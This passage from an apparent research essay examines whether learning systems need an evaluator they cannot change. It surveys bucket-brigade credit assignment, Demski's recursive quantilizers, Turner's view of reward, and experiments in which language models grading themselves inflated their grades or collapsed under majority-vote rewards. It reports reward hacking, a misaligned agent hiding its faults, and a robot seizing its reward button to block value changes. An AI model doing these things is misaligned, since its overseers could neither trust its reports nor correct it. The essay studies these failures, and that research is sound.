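Selection can even increase the danger of irreparable damage, because it requires many trials and removes a harmful learner only after the damage is done. If each new learner has a 1% chance of causing such damage, a generation of 30 has a 26% chance of causing it at least once. Over ten such generations, the chance is about 95%.

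Designers can reduce the harm from failed trials by running them in a simulation, or by using selection to develop an early warning like pain. A simulation helps only with the dangers it includes, and selection can develop a warning only for dangers that earlier learners survived often enough to pass it on. People feel a burn at once, for instance, but not a harmful dose of X-rays, which their ancestors never encountered. If a learner's first serious failure could destroy it, its evaluator has to be right about that danger beforehand, because selection could not correct the evaluator afterward.

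## The case against any permanently fixed level

A fixed evaluator has to be right from the start, and if it is wrong, protecting it from change also preserves the mistake. The fourth answer is to let every part of the learner change, including the evaluator, and rely on the other parts to constrain each change. Demski has worked out this position in the most detail, though he started from a different problem. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, he asks how a learner made of many parts can tell which of them deserve credit for a success. An early design for assigning credit shows why a protected part can seem unavoidable.

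### The bucket brigade

In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began work on classifier systems, which consist of many simple rules. When messages from the environment or other rules satisfy a rule's conditions, the rule can post its own message. Some messages make the system act. Reward often arrives only at the end of a chain of rules, even though the early rules made it possible.

Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, treats each rule as a middleman in an economy. Each rule has a strength s, an estimate of its usefulness. When a rule's conditions are met, it bids c × r × s for the right to act, where r measures how specific the conditions are and c is a small constant such as 1/8. The highest bidders act and pay their bids to the rules whose messages they used. When the environment gives a reward, the rules active at that moment share it equally. A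 rule survives only if later rules pay it, on average, at least as much as it pays earlier ones.

For example, suppose every rule bids an eighth of its strength. Rule A turns a robot towards its charger, and rule B then plugs it in, which earns a reward of 10. B's strength settles at 80, where its bid of 10 equals the reward. That bid goes to A, so A's strength also settles at 80, although A never receives a reward from the environment. The system needs no record of which rules acted. But credit moves back only one step each time the chain runs, so it may take many runs to reach the first rule in a long chain.

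### Rules that live off other rules

Suppose a parasite rule, P, posts the same message as A but does not turn the robot. Holland argues that such a rule usually fails. B also checks the environment, so if the robot is not facing the charger, B does not act, and P loses its bid and gets nothing back. After ten of these failures, P's strength would fall from 80 to about 21, and other rules would outbid it.

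P does better if it acts at the same time as A. The robot turns, B plugs it in, and under Holland's simplest formula B splits its payment equally between the two rules that sent the message. P now earns 5 each time for doing nothing. Holland mentions this case but leaves it aside. By his formula, A's strength would fall to 40, where its bid matches its new income of 5. A rival rule that turns the robot elsewhere, with a steady bid of 7, would then beat A, and the system would choose a worse action. Without P, A would have bid 10 and won.

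Demski reports that parasites proved difficult to eliminate. Unlike Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic, they do not falsify credit. P collects payments under the existing procedure without altering it, so fixing the procedure in place would not help. The procedure pays for sending a message at the right time, whether or not the sender contributed anything.

Some researchers gave up on crediting individual rules and evolved whole sets of them, judging each set by its overall performance. A useless rule can survive inside a good set, but it can no longer take strength from other rules. Demski notes that this approach abandoned Holland's original aim of learning while the task is under way. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum kept the economy but made the price of using an agent a learned estimate of the future reward from using it, and let a new agent enter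 only if its expected utility exceeded that of its direct competitors. Demski thinks credit assignment generally depends on having a prediction, which this price provides.

### A protected layer for prediction

Demski argues that learning to predict is easier than learning to act because a predictor later observes the right answer. Someone who thought rain unlikely and then gets rained on knows to raise their estimate. But if they take the bus and arrive late, they do not know whether the train would have been faster. To learn from the delay, they have to estimate what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

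A common solution is to learn in two stages. In actor-critic methods, a critic learns to predict total future reward, and an actor learns to choose actions that raise the prediction. This works only if the actor cannot change the prediction directly. If it could raise the critic's estimate from 6 to 100, whatever it had just done would appear very successful. Demski concludes, in what he calls an intuitive and conjectural passage, that learners seem doomed to have an "incorruptible" layer for beliefs and a separate layer for action. The protected layer keeps learning, and only its aim of being accurate has to be protected from the actor.

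Demski considers two exceptions. Evolution improves organisms without predicting anything, because reproductive success is itself the feedback. But an animal cannot learn from its own death, so it needs another source of feedback while it is alive. Policy-gradient methods reinforce all the actions that came before a reward, including useless ones, and rely on the errors cancelling out. Demski thinks this requires the learner to meet the same situations repeatedly. He later agreed with a commenter who suggested that methods with one level are merely less efficient than methods with two. That considerably weakens the first half of his dilemma, since a protected layer may speed up learning without being necessary for it.

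### Two aims in one agent

The other half of the dilemma is that the protected layer is optimized only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor useful predictions over useless ones. A delivery robot's predictive layer might use most of its computing time to predict how leaves move. The acting layer would benefit from redirecting that time to traffic, but any channel that allowed this could also allow the predictions to be corrupted.

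Demski describes such a system as two agents, one maximising utility and the other accuracy. The utility maximiser would have reason to remove the division between them, and if it succeeded, it would lose the structure that had allowed it to learn.

One commenter offered himself as a counterexample. He wants accurate beliefs because they help him get what he wants, which is similar to the tree-planting agent's reason for keeping its tree counter accurate. He compares his own predictive system to a pocket calculator, which is useful even though it doesn't share his goals. He thinks the danger is temporary, lasting from when an agent becomes skilled enough to corrupt its beliefs until it understands why it shouldn't.

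The commenter also described how the brain might safely let practical concerns influence learning. The part that acts can influence what a person looks at, how strongly they learn from a given moment, and which memories they replay, but it cannot easily choose the direction in which a belief is corrected. Suppose the evidence pulls a belief with a probability of 0.3 towards 1. A learning rate of 0.1 would move it to 0.37 and a rate of 0 would leave it at 0.3, but no permitted rate would move it to 0.2. Such an agent can neglect a subject or mislead itself by looking only at convenient evidence, but it cannot directly give itself a false belief.

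Demski basically agreed, adding that a very capable agent might one day find good reasons to reorganise even this part of itself. The agent would then need the protection only until it understood the protection's purpose. Neither of them gives a way to tell when the agent has reached that understanding, and the agent's own opinion would be poor evidence.

### Errors that protection preserves

A more direct argument against fixed levels is that designers make mistakes. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski observes that when people write down an objective, they mean that good things lie roughly in some direction, but the learner treats the objective as exact. Suppose designers train a writing system against a fixed grader that counts every split infinitive as an error. The system learns to avoid them, even if it reads thousands of good authors who split infinitives, because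 nothing it reads can change the grader. If it becomes a better learner, it will follow the mistaken rule more consistently.

How much this counts against a fixed evaluator depends on who can still change the evaluator. If the designers can change it but the learner cannot, the designers can delete the rule once they notice the problem. LeCun's stricter proposal prevents both learning and external modification from changing the intrinsic cost, so nobody could correct the kind of error that Byrnes describes. But the agent also could not change its cost by manipulating its designers.

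A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter defended the less strict arrangement in the discussion below *Recursive Quantilizers II*, one of Demski's later posts. Demski had asked whether any fixed way of interpreting human feedback could work for arbitrarily capable systems. The reviewer thought not, but denied that anyone needs one. People could start with something cautious, such as a system that returns to a safe default outside a list of approved situations, then lengthen the list as they learned more and replace any method that stopped working. The reviewer accepted that this requires people to be able to fix problems when they appear. They cannot do this if the system hides its faults until it is too late, and a realistic agent with the wrong goals has a reason to hide them.

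### Feedback that may be wrong at every level

Demski wants the learner to help find the errors, because the people correcting it are fallible too. *Learning Normativity* (2020) uses language learning as an analogy. Children become fluent even though the speech they hear contains mistakes, their teachers sometimes correct them wrongly, and nobody can state all the rules of grammar. Children treat each source as evidence rather than as the final standard. A learner of this kind might discover that a person's feedback is less reliable just before lunch and give feedback from that time less weight.

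Designers have difficulty specifying what a self-modifying learner should optimise. If they cannot specify human values, they can have the system learn them, but then they have to specify how it should learn. If they have it learn that too, they have to specify how it should learn to learn. Each step seems to help but leaves a new top level that may contain an error. Demski therefore wants one process that can accept feedback about all of its own workings, with no separate supervisor exempt from correction.

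His first attempt uses quantilizers, which are deliberately mild optimisers. A quantilizer ranks the options in a "safe" distribution by a value function and picks at random from the top fraction q. If a fraction c of the options would be catastrophic, the chance of picking one is at most c/q. With one catastrophic option in 10,000 and a choice from the top 1%, the risk is at most 1%. An ordinary optimiser would take the highest-ranked option, which might be the catastrophic one if the value function is wrong.

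In the recursive version, each option is a bundle containing an answer to the task, a value function, a safe distribution and a setting for q. The system draws three bundles and selects a new one using the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and q from the third. It repeats this until the distribution of bundles stops changing. The system uses bundles to evaluate other bundles as well as answers, so it has no separate series of higher evaluators.

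### Can the system approve itself?

A stable result need not be good. Suppose every bundle contains the constant evaluator and a safe distribution that proposes only more bundles of the same kind. Another round then produces the same population, so the system is stable, and its evaluator approves of it completely. Demski recognises that there will be "crazy fixed points" and tries to avoid them through the choice of starting distribution. Human feedback against a bundle counts against any starting distribution that leads to it.

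This leaves a gap, as he points out. Harmful bundles in the first generation could select harmless-looking successors that contain subtle bugs and then disappear themselves, so feedback on the final population would never reach them. People could remove particular bundles from the starting distribution, but no higher level would generalise from those corrections. The procedure that turns feedback into updates is also permanently fixed. The first model therefore still has a top level whose errors are hard to correct.

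*Recursive Quantilizers II* replaces the bundles with question-answering systems, which people can ask for a value function or a safe distribution. A different system, drawn from an independent branch of a large tree, evaluates each one. People provide the first value function and safe distribution, and the first round has to take their feedback literally, rejecting systems that behave badly, systems that fail to reject those systems, and so on. Later rounds may interpret the same feedback less literally, the way a person would.

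Independent judges help when they make different mistakes, but not when all of them contain the constant evaluator. A thousand systems that give each other full marks will all be approved, just like one system that grades its own work. The first round keeps such a population out, because human feedback counts in that round whether or not the systems agree with it.

Demski doubts that this is enough, because the risk bound applies to a single round and the process runs for many rounds. If each of 50 rounds carried an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 39%. A comment below the post suggests requiring each round to cut the risk substantially, perhaps by half, which would keep the total below 2%. But the current system would estimate the risk, so one bad estimate could undo the guarantee.

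The safe distribution is another weak point, because it may contain many value systems that are as coherent as the intended one and just as good at preserving themselves. Suppose that one candidate in a million has the intended values and one in 100,000 has some other stable set. To find the intended values, the quantilizer needs q to be about one in a million. The bound on the probability of selecting one of the other sets, c/q, is then 10, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

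The practical version has a further problem because designers would add feedback as they saw what the system did, whereas the ideal process receives all its human feedback before it starts. A partly trained system might already be sure that people were mistaken about something important, and stop listening to them. Demski ends by saying he suspects quantilizers are the wrong starting point. He has not shown that this system would avoid trivially approving itself, though he has described how an open system might.

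Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman in 2021, raised a more general difficulty. A level that accepts feedback about itself stops the regress, but the outcome depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such processes may reach different conclusions. The reviewers found none of the proposed ways of stopping the regress satisfactory, though they considered that acceptable in a research agenda.

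### The rule for accepting corrections

Even a system that can revise every level needs some way to respond to a correction. Demski's *Normativity*, another essay from 2020, describes an updating process that can revise anything, including its standard for what makes an updating process legitimate. A commenter, Bunthut, objected that this still requires a formal system with its own assumptions, which the process could not revise. If it could revise anything, only physics would limit what it became.

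Demski conceded part of this. He compared his aim to a programmable computer, whose rigid hardware can run almost any program, and said his system could have "a rigid learning system underlying it". He measures it against Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis but can never learn to stop weighing them by Bayes' rule. He wants a system that could learn any way of choosing between hypotheses, built on machinery that assumes as little as possible.

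Machinery that assumes very little can exclude very few programs, and the constant evaluator is a short program that a computer can run like any other. Excluding it requires some information about what counts as a good correction. In Demski's later model, that information is the human feedback in the first round. The systems can reinterpret this feedback in later rounds but cannot remove it from the first, while people can add to it or revise it. The feedback is therefore fixed in the same sense as Russell and Norvig's performance standard.

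The rule for accepting corrections could itself be open to correction. A club might require a two-thirds vote to change any of its rules, including the two-thirds rule. The club always has a rule for making changes, but that rule isn't permanent and can be replaced by a vote that satisfies it. Similarly, a Gödel machine can rewrite its test for accepting changes to itself, but only if the rewrite passes the current test.

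A club whose members can amend every rule is protected because its rules do not create its members, who can object to a foolish amendment for reasons of their own. A self-modifying learner may be able to write both its rules and the standards used to judge changes to them. It can do without a permanent rule only if some checks on those changes come from outside it, from people or from results it cannot forge, and if it cannot change the rules so that those checks no longer count.

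## Do learners that control their own grades inflate them?

The proofs about self-grading models and hedonistic agents establish which behaviour scores best, but not whether a real learner ever finds it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks that reinforcement learners may come to value reward somewhat, but that it will not usually be their main aim. Yet experiments on language models since 2025 have repeatedly produced inflated grades.

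### Reinforcement without a desire for reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents, because reward only makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the habits that led to this, such as recognising a can and grasping it. The robot was not thinking about the button, so the press does not strengthen any thoughts about it. Turner accepts that if an agent already acts for the sake of reward, getting reward would strengthen that motive, and that this is one path to wireheading.

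A learner of this kind can only be reinforced for what it does. If the robot has a one in a million chance of pressing its own button on each trial, it has about a 1% chance of pressing it at least once in 10,000 trials. Until it presses the button, the shortcut has no effect on training. If the chance is one in a hundred, the robot will almost certainly press the button within 500 trials, and each press will make another more likely.

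Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner thinks their conditions do not hold in the real world. One method, value iteration, repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it. If a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, an agent trained this way would eventually set off to get it. A real agent cannot explore as thoroughly as this requires, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

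Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward need not make them want reward, since evolution selected organisms for reproducing without making reproduction their overriding aim. Selection also favours agents that pursue anything that coincides with reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects does as well as one that wants reward. This weakens the case for expecting wireheading, but it is little reassurance to a designer who wanted neither agent.

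### Learners that understand their own training

A learner that models its own training can know about the button without having pressed it. Turner thinks it would still leave the button alone, for the same reason that Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents avoid harmful changes to themselves. It would foresee that pressing the button would strengthen the habit of pressing it, and that less rubbish would then reach the bin. Turner therefore advises designers to keep the button away from the robot until the robot can foresee this.

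His colleague Quintin Pope adds that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. In that case, the robot would not inflate its reward, but its designers could no longer correct it.

Turner's answer assumes that the robot chooses plans by the values it has learned. Gwern argued in reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the exchange. For example, a planner might learn to predict reward and choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. If it correctly predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the button and 0.6 for collecting rubbish, it will press the button even if it has never done so before.

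Turner limits his argument to methods that do not plan with a model, and he agrees that AIXI, which explicitly maximises reward, would wirehead. He also says he has not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. The pretraining text includes a great deal about rewards and grades, so such a model may already have learned to reason about reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning.

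### When a model's grade is its reward

Africa and Ting tested their argument about self-grading on two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence each. An external measure scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference summary.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the control condition, the model answered and was rewarded with an external score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the external score was still the reward. In the self-grade condition, the model's grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the model's grade set its reward.

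Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, training compared the reward with a running average and made the model's output more likely if the reward was higher. Suppose a model gives itself 0.9 half the time and 0.4 the other half, for an average of 0.65. Training then makes the 0.9 grades more likely, even if the answers that received them were no better.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The table shows the gap between average self-grade and average accuracy.

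| Task | Grade sets the reward | Grade is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | About 0.92 | About 0.55 |
| Film reviews | About 0.20 | Near zero or negative |
| Arithmetic | Substantial | Near zero or negative |

The models overrated their summaries even when they gained nothing by it. Part of that 0.55 may come from the external measure, which can underrate a good summary that uses different words from the reference. The further 0.37 is better evidence of wireheading, because both conditions used the same measure.

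Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because a guaranteed high grade is more attractive when the task is ambiguous. This fits their theorem, in which manipulation gains at least 1 − r per step over honest work. A model that honestly earns 0.20 can gain 0.80 by inflating its grade, but one that earns 0.95 can gain only 0.05.

Inflation did not always destroy the skill. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, which the researchers take as a sign that a capable model may optimize for both sources of reward. A simpler explanation may be that Mistral stopped learning before it lost the skill. Once a model gives itself a grade of 1 every time, its reward always equals the running average, so training no longer changes it.

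These results do not contradict Turner. The models wrote a grade in every round, so they explored the shortcut from the start, and ordinary reinforcement could inflate the grades even if reward was not the models' goal. The evidence comes from two models, three tasks and a very simple form of manipulation. Africa and Ting also warn that separating grades from reward may not stop a more capable model from inflating its grades, because it might do so to influence whether people deploy it.

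### Learning from a majority vote

Researchers have also trained language models with less direct forms of self-grading. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, without using the correct answers. The model generated 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer among the 32, and 0 otherwise.

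Training with the vote-based reward worked well at first. The model's accuracy on problems outside the training set roughly doubled at its peak with each of three training sets. With two of the sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. The vote-based reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. By then the model was writing essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

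The early gains are possible because a vote can be right more often than a single attempt. Suppose a model attempts ten problems many times each. On six of them, it is right half the time and its wrong answers vary. On the other four, it is right 10% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 34%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each problem, its accuracy rises to 60%, although it has learned nothing new about any of them.

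He, Zuo and colleagues call this sharpening in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). In their analysis, a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant. If the constant is 2 and the answer starts with a probability of 40%, its probability rises to 57%, 73% and 84% over three updates. Each actual training step makes only part of a full update, but the probability still approaches 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result and notes that the favoured answer may be wrong.

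He and colleagues also trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding it for confidence. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct on only three of them. On the rest, it made the model surer of the answer it already preferred. But this sharpening can help on other problems. When they trained the model on six problems where its most confident attempts were mostly wrong, it solved two others that it had previously got wrong.

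The vote may not explain all of the early gains. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which investigates when votes can replace checked answers, notes that other researchers have traced some gains to spurious rewards or to test problems leaking into the training data. It describes the question of when training on votes works as unsettled.

### Why one answer for everything earns full marks

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 20 of 32 attempts and the other 12 answers all differ. Its average reward is 20/32, or about 0.63. If it answers "7" in all 32 attempts, its average reward is 1. The calculation does not use the correct answer, so a model that answers "7" to every problem gets the highest possible reward.

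A model would also earn 1 if it solved every problem correctly in every attempt, or if it gave a different wrong answer to each problem but repeated that answer in every attempt. So rewarding agreement does not by itself explain why training ends with one answer for all problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that giving the same answer to every problem is easier to learn than solving the problems, especially if they are hard.

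*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) gives a more detailed explanation, using a model in which every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The learner's preference on a problem is the sum of a part specific to that problem and a part shared by all of them. With N problems, each specific part receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared part receives a signal from every problem.

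If half the problems lean towards plus and half lean equally strongly towards minus, their effects on the shared part cancel. But if the shared part shifts slightly towards plus by chance, the model becomes more confident on the plus problems and less confident on the minus problems. While the model is still uncertain, greater confidence produces a stronger push from training, so the shared part moves further towards plus.

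This continues until the model is about 79% sure of its preferred answers, after which training suppresses shared shifts. Whether the model collapses depends on which process is faster. More problems slow down the specific parts without slowing the shared part, so the shared shift has longer to grow. The model collapses when the number of problems exceeds roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial chance shift, λ is the strength of the shared part, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 536 problems. Doubling λ would reduce it to slightly less than a quarter of that.

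Ding then trained a small neural network to compare the sum of three digits with the sum of three others, using majority votes as rewards. In one version, swapping the two groups had to reverse the network's answer. This removed the shared part, because any constant bias towards one answer cancelled out. These networks collapsed only when Ding added a shared bias back, and a strong enough bias made virtually every run collapse.

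Rewarding the network for using both answers equally often stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another pattern unrelated to the task. Checking only for a constant answer would therefore miss this failure, just as checking only for a constant evaluator would miss an evaluator that rewards a learner's existing habits.

Ding's explanation is convincing for these small networks, but it predicts collapse less reliably. Predictions based on each network's untrained state correctly put the risk of collapse above or below 50% in 71% of cases, and they usually underestimated the risk. One kind of network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

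### Rewards for confidence

Other methods reward a model directly for being confident. He et al. compared four of these with majority voting and found that each eventually lowered accuracy, though in different ways.

One method scores an answer by multiplying the probabilities that the model gave to each word or word fragment in it. If every fragment has a probability of 0.9, a two-fragment answer scores 0.81 but a ten-fragment answer scores only 0.35, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two other methods, which reward low average uncertainty, produced repetitive text because a model can assign a very high probability to a phrase it has just repeated. A fourth method, self-certainty, declined more gradually, as did majority voting.

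Majority voting and confidence rewards also differ in how much they harm performance on other tasks. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model that has collapsed under majority voting may still reason in an orderly way and then insert a wrong final answer, so it does about as well as before on coding and general knowledge. Confidence rewards harm these tasks more because they concentrate the model's output on a small set of words. However, majority voting doesn't always leave the reasoning intact, since Shafayat and colleagues observed that it can also lead to random text.

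*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that only one of the models it tested, a small one specialised in mathematics, stayed stable under prolonged training when majority voting supplied the reward. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty.

### What delays the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies, and He and colleagues studied the effect of using fewer problems.

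| Remedy | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training at the peak | Kept nearly all of the gain | Correct answers for a small test set, such as 1% of the problems |
| Take votes from a frozen copy of the original model | Stable, with similar accuracy | A copy that training does not change |
| Use only the easiest third of the problems | No collapse in three passes through the data | A measure of difficulty, which can be how often the model agrees with itself |
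| Use few problems | Stable with up to 128, collapse with 512 or more | A limit on the training data |

The frozen copy is most relevant to whether a component must stay fixed. The model wrote these labels itself but could not change them once training began, so it could no longer raise the reward just by making its new answers agree with each other. It lost little by not updating its votes. The drawback, as with other fixed evaluators, is that any mistakes in the original votes also stay.

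Training on a small set of problems prevented the collapse, partly because the model stopped learning. Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on a test of only 30 problems and found that it quickly settled on one answer for each. They suggest that it then received no further signal to change, whereas a large set keeps supplying new problems on which the model can become more consistent.

### Is collapse inherent?

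Researchers also disagree about model collapse, a related problem in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. It can happen without any grading. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, treat it as a separate limit on self-improvement, caused by a loss of information that would affect even a system with perfect knowledge of itself. They cite a 2024 result by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny fraction of generated data can cause collapse, so that enlarging the training set no longer improves performance.

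Suppose 1% of the texts in a collection use a rare but correct method, and a model learns from 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that its sample contains no example of the method. If each later model learns only from the previous model's output, a method that has disappeared will not return. This loss is inherent in replacing all the data with model output, but designers can keep the method in the data by also training every model on the same real texts that use it.

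The view that collapse is an engineering fault is based on remedies like these. Shafayat and colleagues list several that others have proposed, including mixing data sources, checking generated data reliably, and training against bad examples. They consider it unclear how far findings about model collapse apply to reinforcement learning, where a model does not simply imitate its own output.

For reinforcement learning, the strongest evidence that collapse is inherent comes from He and colleagues. They varied four important settings across five kinds of self-generated reward and found that the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They suggest collapse may be a fundamental limitation.

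The best counterevidence is that Ding's network without a shared part never collapsed and that training on frozen votes was stable. These results are compatible with those of He et al., who changed the settings of a loop in which the model kept supplying its own reward. Frozen votes take the reward out of the model's control, and Ding's redesigned network builds in the fact that exchanging the groups reverses the correct answer. Tuning probably cannot prevent collapse in a long-running loop on a large set of problems, but a different design might.

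He et al. favour rewards that the model cannot influence, such as the result of running a program or checking a proof. In their preliminary tests with such a reward, the model kept improving without the same collapse. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) similarly find that self-improvement is strongest where formal checks are available and weakest where a model relies on its own assessment.

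### Control, reward and exploration

A learner is likely to inflate its grade if it controls the grade, its reward depends on the grade, and it explores enough to find the shortcut. Africa and Ting provide the clearest evidence that reward matters, because their models inflated grades more when the grades counted toward reward. The frozen votes show that removing the learner's control over the grade helps. The evidence for exploration is less direct, since none of these experiments varied how hard the shortcut was to find.

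A learner can find this shortcut without stumbling on it by chance. When a model is trained by majority vote, each small increase in agreement among its answers raises its reward, so training can gradually lead it to answer "7" to everything. A planner that predicts its reward accurately may find the shortcut without ever trying it.

Even if a learner can find the shortcut only by chance, a low probability protects it only temporarily. The robot with a one in a million chance of pressing its button on each trial has about a 1% chance of pressing it within 10,000 trials, but about a 95% chance within three million.

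## What happens when a search adjusts its own step size or its own target

The models that graded themselves collapsed because they could raise their own rewards. A search that can shrink its own steps can also get stuck, even when its evaluator is accurate and the search cannot change it. A neural network that learns to match its own output can end up giving the same output for every input, although it has no separate way to change its grade. Neither case involves tampering with a goal, so the component that needs protection may not be the one that holds the goal.

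### Why evolved step sizes shrink

An evolutionary search copies its better candidates, changes the copies at random, and repeats. The mutation rate determines how large or how frequent the changes are. No single rate suits a whole search, because large changes help find a promising region and small ones help fine-tune a solution within it. Many systems therefore let the rate evolve too. Each candidate has its own rate and passes a slightly altered copy of it to its offspring.

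A search that adjusts its own step size can get stuck near a local peak, where most changes make a candidate worse. Suppose every candidate there has a value of 1, and small steps produce offspring with the same value. With large steps, one offspring in 20 reaches a higher peak, with a value of 2, and the rest have a value of 0. The average is 1 for small steps and 0.1 for large ones, so a search that favors the higher average chooses small steps, even though only large steps can reach the higher peak.

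A successful offspring would spread its large step size along with its value of 2, but it has to appear before selection eliminates large steps. If ten large-step candidates have one offspring each, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. Otherwise, all ten offspring score 0, and selection removes them along with their tendency to take large steps.

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested this on digital organisms, programs that copy themselves in a simulated world. Organisms that could perform certain logic functions ran faster and so reproduced faster. The researchers first tried 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per organism per generation. After about 15,000 generations, populations with a rate of about 4.6 were the fittest.

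When the mutation rate could evolve, it always ended far below the best rate, 4.6. In populations that started with a rate of 10, it fell past 4.6 and kept falling. Their final fitness was nearly ten orders of magnitude lower than that of populations held at 4.6, and populations that started with a low rate did even worse.

The researchers also ran contests between two groups of organisms that were identical except that one mutated at the best long-term rate and the other did not mutate. The organisms without mutations drove their rivals extinct in all 50 contests, each time in fewer than 40 generations. In the earlier experiments, the best long-term rate had produced the highest fitness only from about generation 230 onwards, so the contests ended long before mutation could give an advantage.

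### Valleys and waiting times

Clune and colleagues built simpler fitness landscapes with a valley of adjustable width between two peaks. With no valley or a narrow one, evolution found nearly the best mutation rate, and the populations did slightly better than with any constant rate. With wider valleys, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell. This fall reinforces itself, because a population with a lower rate takes longer to cross the valley, which gives even lower rates more time to take over.

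Further contests showed that this wait mattered. In one set, organisms with the best rate, 0.24, competed with organisms that had a rate of 0.06. The lower rate took over in 24 of 250 contests (about 10%) when all the organisms started on the lower peak, but never when one organism with the higher rate started on the far side of the valley. The landscape changed every 300 generations, and each change started a new wait. If each wait carried an independent 10% risk of takeover, at least one takeover within 50 changes would be almost certain.

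Letting the mutation rate change less often did not solve the problem for Clune and colleagues. They varied the frequency of these changes by a factor of 10,000, which affected how quickly the rate fell but not where it ended up.

Changing environments can favour larger steps. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* explains that a population far from a peak has more beneficial mutations available, so a higher mutation rate can help after the environment shifts. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes a model of protein evolution by Earl and Deem in which larger changes became dominant when the landscape shifted faster or further. However, Clune and colleagues also tried changing environments with their digital organisms, and the evolved rates were still too low. Designers therefore cannot count on a changing task to raise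 step sizes far enough.

### A search that may never escape

More time does not necessarily help a search that adjusts its own step size find a better solution. Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, studies a search that keeps the better of a parent and its offspring. It lengthens its step after an improvement and shortens it after a failure. Rudolph places this search at a local optimum, with a better region some distance away. Each attempt that misses the better region shortens the next step, which makes the next attempt less likely to reach it.

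Suppose the first attempt has a 10% chance of reaching the better region and each failure halves that chance, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even with unlimited attempts, the search has only about a 19% chance of reaching that region. With a constant 10% chance, it would almost certainly get there within 100 attempts.

Rudolph proves that the search can stay stuck forever even if its steps come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very large jumps much more often than a bell curve does. The steps still shrink too quickly. Producing several offspring at a time does not remove the problem if their number stays fixed. Glasmachers later showed in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy to a Critical Point* that this type of search approaches a critical point wherever it starts. A critical point is roughly a place where small steps stop bringing progress, and it need not be the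 best solution.

One remedy is to shrink the steps more slowly. If the chances of success were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, falling in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, the search would eventually escape, but it would be very slow to fine-tune a solution. Rudolph prefers to leave the ordinary steps alone and add one offspring per generation whose step comes from a fixed distribution. The ordinary steps can then shrink without limit, because the extra offspring always has some chance of reaching any region.

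The fixed component here is a small part of the search operator. It serves the same purpose as the minimum instruction probabilities in Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which the learner could not reduce to zero. But the guarantee does not limit how long the search takes. If the extra offspring has a one in a million chance of reaching the better region, the search will need a million generations on average.

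### Judging step sizes by their best result

A fixed minimum step is simpler, but a minimum large enough for early exploration may be too large for later fine-tuning. *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (Kumar, Liu, Miikkulainen and Stone, 2022) therefore lets the mutation rate change freely. The method divides the candidates into groups and gives each group its own rate. It scores each rate by the best change in its group instead of the average change, keeps the rates with the best scores, and alters them slightly for the next generation.

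In the earlier example, a group of 20 offspring made with large steps has a 64% chance of containing at least one with a value of 2. The group's best value therefore averages about 1.28, compared with 1 for small steps, so large steps now do better.

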